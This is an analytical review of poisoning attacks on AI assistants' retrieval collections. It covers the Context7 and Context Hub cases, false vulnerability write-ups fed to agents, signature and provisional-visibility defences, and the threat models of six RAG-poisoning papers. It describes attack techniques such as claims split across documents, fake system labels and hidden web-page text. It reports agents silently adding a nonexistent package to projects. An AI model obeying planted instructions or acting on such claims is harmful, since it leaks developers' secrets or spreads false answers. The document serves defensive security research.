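Context7, run by the company Upstash, let a library's maintainers write rules for AI assistants and passed those rules on unfiltered. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that the software had more than eight million downloads and that anyone with a GitHub account could register a library. According to *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, a malicious rule could make a developer's assistant send the developer's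 passwords and keys to the attacker and delete files when the assistant made a routine request for documentation. Upstash has added filtering. PointGuard AI's *ContextCrush Flaw Turns AI Documentation Into Malicious Instructions* reports no confirmed use of the flaw in a real attack at the time of disclosure.

A developer who examined Context7 before connecting it would have found little evidence of a problem, since the harmful text could arrive later. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to assistants connected through MCP, notes that a tool's description stays the same while the content it returns can change at any time.

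Contributors to Context Hub, launched by the AI educator Andrew Ng, propose documents on GitHub, and the maintainers have to accept them before any assistant can fetch them. Mickey Shmueli tested what happens when a bad document gets past this review, and published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. His planted document told assistants to use a software package that did not exist. If an assistant added the package to a project, an attacker could presumably publish harmful code under that name later.

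Shmueli ran the test 240 times in isolated environments, with two sets of documentation, three of Anthropic's models and four effort levels. Haiku, the smallest model, wrote the fake package into the project every time and never warned the developer. According to a summary on daily.dev, the mid-sized Sonnet wrote it into the project in 53% of runs, and only Opus, the largest, reliably avoided it. Results also varied widely between models in Lasso's tests of false health claims.

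According to Beauceron Security's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester*, Shmueli develops a rival to Context Hub. His 100% figure covers only what happens after a document is accepted, not how often the maintainers would accept such a document. A reviewer who knew the library would probably notice a nonexistent package, but one working through hundreds of proposals for unfamiliar libraries might not.

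### Claims that nobody can check yet

The speed that makes security feeds useful also makes them easy to abuse. The first explanations of a new software flaw often come from blogs and public code repositories, where anyone can post. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested how one false explanation affects an AI agent that analyses such flaws. They added a false write-up to a private copy of a collection of 8,651 security write-ups, and in some tests they withheld the correct write-ups that would have competed with it.

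One test gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 false claims about eleven real flaws. Each claim was that some protective feature blocked the attack, so an agent that accepted it might leave a serious flaw unfixed. The agent rejected the claims about three well-known flaws, including Log4Shell from 2021. For seven flaws that appeared after the model's training data ended, it accepted the false claim every time. An earlier model had accepted the claim about the last flaw, in the database software Redis, but Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of Redis to reject it.

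Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent can use to contradict a claim. They sort claims into those it can check in the code it can see, those it can judge from its training, and those about the behaviour of outside software it can't see. Agents rejected nearly all of the claims they could check in code and accepted nearly all of those about outside software. The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker because the researchers categorised the real flaws partly from the results. One false claim in their practice puzzles, supposedly about unseen software, failed in the full test because the agent found code that contradicted it.

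Instructing the agent to separate what it could verify from what it couldn't cut adoption from 100% to about zero in five puzzles where it also had source code to check. With a newly announced flaw, the agent may have nothing else to check, and the instruction then makes it more cautious without giving it the correct information. Reading several sources has the same limit, since there may be no correct source on the first day. Park and colleagues recommend treating a plan that rests on one uncheckable claim as provisional and asking a person before acting on it. Each planted write-up took them 30 to 60 minutes to produce.

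### Signed documents from a dishonest source

A feed can carry signatures instead of fixed hashes, so its content can change. The publisher signs each new document with a private key, and the operator's software rejects anything unsigned or forged. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) applies this idea to government assistants that answer questions about tax and benefits. Each document's signed record holds its hash, source, trust level and date, and the search multiplies a passage's similarity score by a factor based on its trust level.

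Patil claims that if a proportion $p$ of the collection is signed, an outsider's success rate is at most

$$(1-p)\times \text{the rate with no defence}.$$

By that formula, signing 90% of documents would cut a 10% success rate to 1%. This assumes that unsigned documents are spread evenly over all subjects. An attacker who can choose the question would pick one that the unsigned documents answer, where the signatures give no protection.

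Signatures do even less against insiders. Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 malicious documents and 200 questions. By itself, the signature check blocked unsigned and forged documents. Attacks by an insider with a valid key succeeded 8.0% of the time, and 11.0% when the insider also knew how the defence worked. Both rates were the same as with no defence. When insiders replaced existing documents instead of adding new ones, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. The rates are low for a poisoning test even without a defence, so they are better evidence that signatures made no difference than of how often a real insider would succeed.

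Anyone who can publish through an approved feed is effectively an insider, even if they don't work for its operator. Someone who has stolen a staff member's password, for example, will produce documents with valid signatures.

Patil's fuller system also compared new documents with trusted ones already in the collection. An early version compared vectors, and Patil reported that it caught even small changes to a published amount. But in tests reported in a later version, comparing vectors missed 81.6% of 430 altered amounts in real US tax publications. Patil therefore switched to extracting the numbers and comparing those, which caught all 430. Detection fell to 69.1% against an attacker who knew the method, because the software didn't recognise amounts written in unusual ways.

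The 430 amounts all appeared in at least two places, so there was always something to compare them with. Comparison also has trouble with correct new information. If the tax authority raises a deduction, the first document with the new figure disagrees with every older document, just as a false one would. US tax amounts change on a regular schedule, so Patil uses a calendar of expected changes. Nobody could draw up such a calendar for security flaws or product recalls.

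### Showing new text before the checks are finished

Checks take time, so a feed's operator has to decide what the assistant does with new text until they finish. Holding the text back is safest, but a security bulletin may be most useful in its first hour. *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, published in October 2026, proposes a compromise. It assumes an attacker who supplies between 0.1% and 5% of the incoming stream and may control a source the operator has already authorised. It cites Patil's insider result as the reason not to rely on provenance alone.

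In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, a new item goes through these steps.

1. The software gives the item a time limit, $T_p$, and lets the assistant search it straight away, on equal terms with older text.
2. A checker examines its source and, separately, its content. The item has to pass both, so a valid signature can't make up for suspicious text.
3. If it passes in time, it stays. If the limit runs out first, the software hides it.
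4. If it passes after that, it comes back as trusted text. It never gets a second trial period.
5. If somebody later finds that it was malicious, the operator can withdraw it, along with its batch or everything from its source.

A separate program, which doesn't wait for the checker, enforces the limit. This matters most when the checker falls behind. In a simulation with a backlog fifty times the limit, items stayed visible for about one limit with the separate program and about fifty without it. The guarantee is

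$$E_u \le T_p + \delta_{\mathrm{hide}},$$

where $E_u$ is the time that an unchecked item is visible and $\delta_{\mathrm{hide}}$ is the delay before a decision to hide it takes effect. When the researchers used the database's own filter to hide items, that delay reached about 0.43 seconds, so a limit of one second could mean nearly a second and a half.

The experiment compared four policies on 600 posts from old internet newsgroups, with planted passages written to match particular questions. The table gives the median number of times searches returned planted text when the checker was delayed and the limit was one second.

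| Policy | Planted text returned | When honest new text first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Show everything, check nothing | 49 | At once |
| Check first, then show | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |
| Show at once, check later, no limit | 34 | At once |
| Show at once, hide after one second if unchecked | 7 | At once |

When the checker kept up, the last two policies gave the same result, 3 each, so the limit helps only during a backlog. But in the backlog tests on simulated data, every honest item also hit the time limit and disappeared, typically for about five seconds.

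Real checks may take far longer than these. If a person at the thermostat company reviews new supplier notices within a day and the limit is an hour, a genuine recall notice would appear for an hour, vanish for most of the day and then return, so customers would get different answers depending on when they asked. Checking first is probably better for a help assistant, but a team responding to new software flaws might accept the gap.

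The figures in the table also assume a checker that makes no mistakes. When the researchers replaced it with a real detector tuned on one kind of planted passage, the detector caught 125 of 128 passages of that kind but only 4 of 64 passages of a variation it was not tuned on. It also rejected 65 of 320 honest posts. Planted passages that it wrongly approved were still visible when the test ended, because the time limit applies only to text awaiting a decision.

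Removing everything the compromised source had supplied got rid of all the planted text, but collateral removal of honest text was about 83%. Removing only the affected batch reduced that to about 43%, and removing only the planted items reduced it to zero. The last option works only if the operator knows exactly which items were planted. An operator who knows that a supplier's account was stolen, but not when, would have to remove everything the supplier sent or leave some of the planted text in place.

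## Which routes published attacks assume and which they test

Most research on corpus poisoning doesn't test how an attacker would get text into the collection. Each paper's threat model, the passage that states what the attacker knows and can do, usually includes editing a wiki or publishing a web page as possible routes. In the experiments, though, the researchers add the planted text themselves.

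Later papers mostly keep the question-and-answer tests from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou and colleagues) and change the planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, in which the planted text calls the right answer outdated. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the false answer between two documents so that neither looks false alone. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the false answer in an invented story about a recent correction. *DenialRAG* describes a short passage that states the right answer and denies it, and *Confundo* trains a small language model to write the planted text.

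These six are among the 42 papers on attacks that Xu and colleagues classed as starting in the corpus, but they are not a random sample.

| Attack | Routes the paper names | Planted texts per question | How the text got into the tests | Events measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Wikipedia edits, fake news, malicious websites, insiders | 5 | Added directly | Retrieval, use |
| CorruptRAG | Wikipedia, Reddit | 1 | Added directly | Retrieval, use |
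| InceptionRAG | Wikipedia edits, forum posts, public websites | 2 | Added directly | Retrieval, use |
| DenialRAG | Wikipedia edits, web pages, company wikis, uploads, third-party imports | 1 | Added directly | Retrieval, use |
| ToxicRAG | None in particular | 1 | Added directly | Retrieval, use |
| Confundo | Scraped web documents | 1 | Added to documents before cutting; in one test, scraped from a web page | Ingestion, retrieval, use |

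None of the six measured whether a source would accept the text or how long the text would stay there.

### PoisonedRAG and the 6.5% figure

Zou and colleagues give evidence for only one of their four routes, Wikipedia. They cite Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% estimate and reason that a few edits would be enough because their attack needs only a few short texts.

That reasoning treats a success rate as a number of available pages, but an attacker placing five edits has only about a 6.5% chance of success with each. CorruptRAG, a later paper, makes a stronger claim. It cites the same study, without the figure, as having demonstrated that manipulating Wikipedia pages is practical, although Carlini and colleagues had only estimated how often this would work.

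Zou and colleagues ran their main tests on three question sets, each with its own collection of passages. Natural Questions has about 2.7 million passages and HotpotQA about 5.2 million, both from Wikipedia, while MS MARCO has about 8.8 million from web pages. The researchers targeted 100 questions in each set and planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model and no special knowledge of the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97% of the targeted questions in Natural Questions, 99% in HotpotQA and 91% in MS MARCO.

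The system gave the model five passages per question, the same number the attack planted. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead, at most a tenth could be planted, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%.

The researchers also ran what they call a real-world scenario. They split the articles in the English Wikipedia dump of 20 December 2018 into 100-word blocks, which produced 21,015,324 passages, and added five texts per question. The attack succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time, about as well as it did on the Natural Questions collection, which is about one-eighth the size. This is good evidence that size alone protects a collection very little. But the researchers added the texts to the copy years after Wikimedia had made it, and several more things would have to happen for an edit to Wikipedia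 to have the same effect.

- Editors would have to leave the text in place. Each planted text opens with a copy of the target question, which would look odd in an encyclopaedia article.
- The text would have to be live when the dump program reached the article, and this would have to happen for five separate edits. Putting all five texts in one article would mean repeating one claim five times in about 200 words.
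- The operator would have to load that dump and not an older or newer one.
- The text would have to come through the cutting in a useful form. The planted texts went in as complete passages, but an edit gets whatever boundaries the article gives it.

The last of these is easy to estimate. If software cuts an article every $C$ words, it will split a text of $L$ words at a random position with probability

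$$\frac{L-1}{C},$$

which is 39% for a forty-word text and 100-word blocks. A text that escapes the cut still shares its block with about sixty words on something else, which makes it a weaker match for the question.

When Zou and colleagues left the copied question out of their planted text, the success rate fell from 97% to 69% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 57% on MS MARCO, but stayed near 100% on HotpotQA. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the question and gave each planted document a plausible title, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 79% to 56%. An attacker who writes text that an editor might accept therefore loses about 25 percentage points on Natural Questions, before counting the edits that somebody reverts.

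In one respect, the test is harder for an attacker than editing Wikipedia would be. Zou and colleagues only added text, but a Wikipedia editor can also delete the correct sentence, so that no passage from that article contradicts the false one. The threat models of InceptionRAG and ToxicRAG explicitly exclude changing or deleting existing documents, although a Wikipedia edit usually changes an existing one.

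### Five edits with uncertain entry

The 97% result can be combined with the 6.5% estimate. If each of five edits has an independent chance $p$ of reaching the collection, the attack's overall success rate is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{5-j}\,s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is its success rate once $j$ texts are in. With $p = 6.5\%$, none of the five gets in 71% of the time, exactly one gets in 25% of the time, and two or more get in 4% of the time. The result depends mostly on $s_1$, the success rate with one text, while the 97% is $s_5$.

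Lu and colleagues reran PoisonedRAG with one text per question, and it succeeded on 30% to 46% of the questions from Natural Questions, depending on the model. Using those rates for $s_1$ gives an overall rate of about 9% to 15%. Carlini and colleagues also mention a more generous 32% chance per edit, which would give an overall rate between about a quarter and two-thirds.

These figures are rough because Lu and colleagues used different models and a far smaller collection, and because five edits making the same claim are not independent, since an editor who finds one may search for the rest. Still, the calculation shows why researchers should report success rates for one, two and three planted texts as well as for five. Someone who runs a wiki or a help desk could then combine those rates with their own estimate of how many planted texts would get through.

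### Attackers with fewer texts

The CorruptRAG paper also objects to the five texts, but because of their number rather than how they would get in. It checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. Five planted texts will therefore almost always outnumber the genuine evidence. The paper calls planting that many costly, easy to detect and impractical, and allows its own attacker one text per question.

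The DenialRAG paper also limits its attacker to one text of at most 100 words, to match somebody who can edit one public paragraph, create one web page or change one entry in a company's knowledge base. This attacker can't query the assistant or read the rest of the collection. Of the five attacks compared, DenialRAG was the most successful on all three question sets with the small model Mistral-7B, but other attacks did better with some other models.

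InceptionRAG needs two texts to reach the model. One might say that Argentina won an Olympic title, and the other that the same team won that title and the 2018 World Cup. A filter that checks them one at a time finds no false answer to the question about the World Cup. With ten passages retrieved and no defence, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time on Natural Questions and 90.3% on HotpotQA. Against a filter that looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention, it succeeded 72.3% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks.

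Splitting the claim between two texts helps it get past filters, but both texts then have to get into the collection. If each had an independent 6.5% chance of reaching a Wikipedia dump, both would get there about 0.4% of the time. The researchers also add labels that imitate system messages, a subject line containing the question, and a footer of keywords. Software may accept these as ordinary formatting, but a Wikipedia editor or forum moderator would probably delete them.

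These papers call their settings realistic or practical because the attacker has fewer or shorter texts or knows less about the system, but they all assume that whatever the attacker writes gets into the collection. Some of the attacks also involve querying the assistant, which an attacker who can add text can't always do. InceptionRAG's attacker tests wordings on the victim's system, with up to 25 queries per question, and CorruptRAG suggests asking the assistant for the correct answer first. A stranger who emails a company can put text in its mailboxes but can't question its internal assistant. An employee can do both, and so can someone who posts on a forum that a public assistant searches.

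### What a small test collection does to the results

Lu and colleagues are the most open about what they leave out, writing that whether a particular system would grant their attacker write access is "outside the scope of the evaluation". They placed nothing in a public search engine, a live knowledge base or anyone's account.

ToxicRAG succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases, depending on the questions and the model. But for the main tests, Lu and colleagues indexed only the genuine passages linked to their 100 questions, not the millions in the full collections, and added 100 planted documents.

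| Questions from | Genuine passages | Planted documents | Planted share of the collection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | 44–47% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 33% | 74–80% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 1.1% | 61–63% |

The success rate falls with the planted share, but the questions also differ between the sets, so the share may not be the cause. In a separate test on HotpotQA, Lu and colleagues increased the collection to as many as 100,000 genuine passages and report that ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than that of the simpler version of CorruptRAG.

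The small collection has a clearer effect on the retrieval figures. Lu and colleagues count a retrieval as successful if it returns any planted document, even one written for a different question. They report 100% success for Natural Questions, but five passages drawn at random from that collection would include a planted document about 95% of the time. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't show whether the right document came back.

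They also report two success rates on Natural Questions for what appear to be the same settings, 88% in the main comparison and 71% in a test of different retrievers. Each rate comes from a single run, and they warn that the runs may have used different questions. The 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead of between 5 and 9 points over the next-best attack on that set.

Results for the same attack also vary between research groups. According to Mohanty and colleagues' summary, the simpler version of CorruptRAG originally succeeded 87% to 98% of the time, but in Lu and colleagues' rerun it succeeded 28% to 58% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues reran PoisonedRAG with its original texts on the full Natural Questions collection and got 79% rather than 97%, which they attribute to a different retriever and different models. Any of these rates could be far off as a forecast for an operator's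 own system, even if the planted text were certain to get into the collection.

### Documents that software cuts up first

*Confundo* tests the ingestion step that the other papers skip. It argues that earlier attacks look strong partly because the test documents are too short to need splitting. In deployed systems, a split can fall in the middle of the planted text, and people seldom phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected.

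The Confundo paper tested its attack on questions about the Harry Potter books, news stories and scanned documents, retrieving three 128-token passages per question. On the Harry Potter questions, with Meta's Llama 3 8B writing the answers, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time with texts of about 31 words. The best of four earlier attacks succeeded 54% of the time with texts of 115 words.

When users reworded the questions, Confundo lost 7%, while the earlier attacks lost a further 40% to 50%. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions in their tests of PoisonedRAG, its success rates fell by only 6 to 12 percentage points. But they had five intact texts competing for five places, so a reworded question could fail to retrieve one or two of them without much effect.

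Confundo does better because its training software splits each draft at a random point, scores both pieces and rewards the model for the better one. The model therefore learns to write text in which either half can carry out the attack on its own. Without what the paper calls pipeline optimization, the success rate fell from 88% to 62% with one model and 59% with another.

The people who made this comparison also designed one of the competing attacks and tuned it for these conditions. But Nie and colleagues independently found that cutting badly weakened three earlier attacks, so the main point is probably sound. An operator who tests a system with an older attack and sees it fail might therefore wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

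Of the six papers, only *Confundo* followed text from a web page into an index, and it did so in one small experiment. The researchers built a home page for an invented academic and hid planted text in the page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it. A RAG system could answer 40 questions about this person from the ordinary version of the page, but only two after scraping the altered version.

The researchers present this as a way for website owners to stop others from using their pages without permission. It is also a fair test of the last three events for someone who controls a website, since the owner decides what the page contains and how long it stays up. It leaves out the search engine, because the researchers gave the page to the system themselves. Success was also easier than in the other tests, because the planted text only had to stop the system from giving the right answer, and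 the person asked about was invented, so no other source could contradict the text.

### Is it fair to assume write access?

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, who designed WARP, doubt that attackers can usually write to curated document stores. The CorruptRAG paper calls the assumption of write access realistic and adds that it is widely used in research, but wide use doesn't show that the assumption is realistic.

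Researchers have better reasons to assume access. If they assume that every planted text gets into the collection, any difference between two attacks must come from the text, the retriever or the model. In a test on the live web, the results would also depend on how quickly a particular moderator acted that day. Such a test would also put false statements in front of real people. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov avoided this by simulating their posts, so their critique applies partly to their own experiment, although they chose pages that strangers can actually write on.

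The second argument is that defenders should plan for a strong attacker. Zou and colleagues justify assuming that the attacker knows the retriever by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its enemies know how it works. The principle supports that assumption, since many retrievers are public, but it doesn't justify assuming write access. Kerckhoffs allowed the enemy to know the method but not to have the key, and permission to write in a curated store is closer to a key than to knowledge of the method.

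A defender may still want to assume that an attacker has already got text into the collection. Someone choosing between two filters for retrieved passages learns more from a test that starts with the planted text in place, and a hospital would reasonably want to know what one false document could do even if it thinks one is unlikely to get in.

Assuming that the attacker's text is already in the collection can make the results misleading for other decisions. Suppose the thermostat company can either buy a better filter or stop its assistant from searching the customer forum. A standard poisoning test would show some benefit from the filter but none from disconnecting the forum, because the test adds the text either way. This may be one reason so few of the defences in Xu and colleagues' survey act on the corpus.

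Assuming that a planted text gets into the collection also doesn't fully isolate what the text can do there, because its wording affects both whether it gets in and what it does. An attacker who never has to get past an editor can open with a copy of the question or add a fake system label, so the test measures the effect of texts that might never get in. Researchers could avoid this without posting anything by asking experienced Wikipedia editors or forum moderators which planted texts they would remove, then reporting success rates only for the rest. None of the six papers reports doing this.

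### Disclosures and security catalogues

EchoLeak and ConfusedPilot, both security company disclosures, showed planted text getting through all five events on a commercial product, but neither reported how often it worked.

The two kinds of evidence can't simply be multiplied together, because they concern different systems and mostly involve different kinds of planted text. Disclosures tend to involve instructions that make an assistant leak data, while these six attacks rely mainly on false claims. Zou and colleagues compared instructions with false claims in 2024 by planting a plain order to give the wrong answer. The order succeeded 62%, 93% and 71% of the time on the three question sets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for their false claims. The models in those tests are now old, and nobody has published the same comparison on the products in the disclosures.

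Security catalogues, which companies use as checklists, only briefly describe how attackers get text into a collection. In ATLAS, a public list of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, the entry for RAG poisoning describes an attacker placing content somewhere that the system indexes. ATLAS lists finding out which sources a system indexes as a separate step, which an attacker can do by reading public documentation or questioning the assistant. The six papers skip this step. They assume that the attacker's text will end up in the collection, even though the attacker usually can't see what is in it.

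The 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists insiders and unverified data providers among the possible sources of poisoned data. It also gives the example of a job applicant whose résumé contains hidden instructions for the software that screens it. The applicant needs no special access, because the employer has asked for the document. Neither catalogue reports how often any of these routes works.

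### Routes named and routes tested

The next table lists the routes that the six papers name and, for each, the closest anyone has come to testing whether an attacker can get text in that way, in those papers or elsewhere.

| Route | Papers naming it, of six | Closest test of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a public wiki | 4 | Estimate from edit logs, with no edits made |
| Publishing a web page | 4 | Pages that live assistants read, some found by ordinary search |
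| Posting on a forum | 2 | Simulated posts added to real search results |
| Writing to a company's files or wiki | 2 | False reports on a real company drive, timed but with no success rate |
| Uploading a file | 1 | Altered files given to real products, mostly affecting only the uploader |
| Sending email or a support ticket | 0 | Single demonstrations on real products |
| Writing to an assistant's memory | 0 | Lab tests on open-source agents; counts of real marketing links |
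| Supplying a data feed | 1 | Simulations, and false documents added to test copies |
| Buying a lapsed web address | 0 | Purchased domains that received real download requests |

Researchers name wikis as often as any other route, but the evidence that this route works is an estimate. Web pages are the best-tested route, but most of those tests come from work on search and marketing, which papers on stored indexes seldom draw on.

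None of the six threat models includes email or support tickets, although attacks through these routes need no editor's approval and are among the most clearly demonstrated on real products. This is probably because the standard question sets come from Wikipedia and the web. Testing tickets would require a large collection of genuine ones, and companies rarely publish their customers' messages. Without this data, it is also hard to test how planted text competes with real correspondence, which often contains several conflicting answers to one question.

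Company files are easier to imitate, but test documents made from encyclopaedia questions, like those in the ConfusedPilot study, don't include the drafts, duplicates and outdated policies of a working drive. Planted text might be more effective in a working drive because the model regularly processes contradictions there, or less effective because the text competes with more documents.

The omission of lapsed web addresses is stranger. Two of the six papers cite Carlini and colleagues to show that an attacker can edit Wikipedia, and the same study tested lapsed addresses more directly than Wikipedia edits, by buying some.
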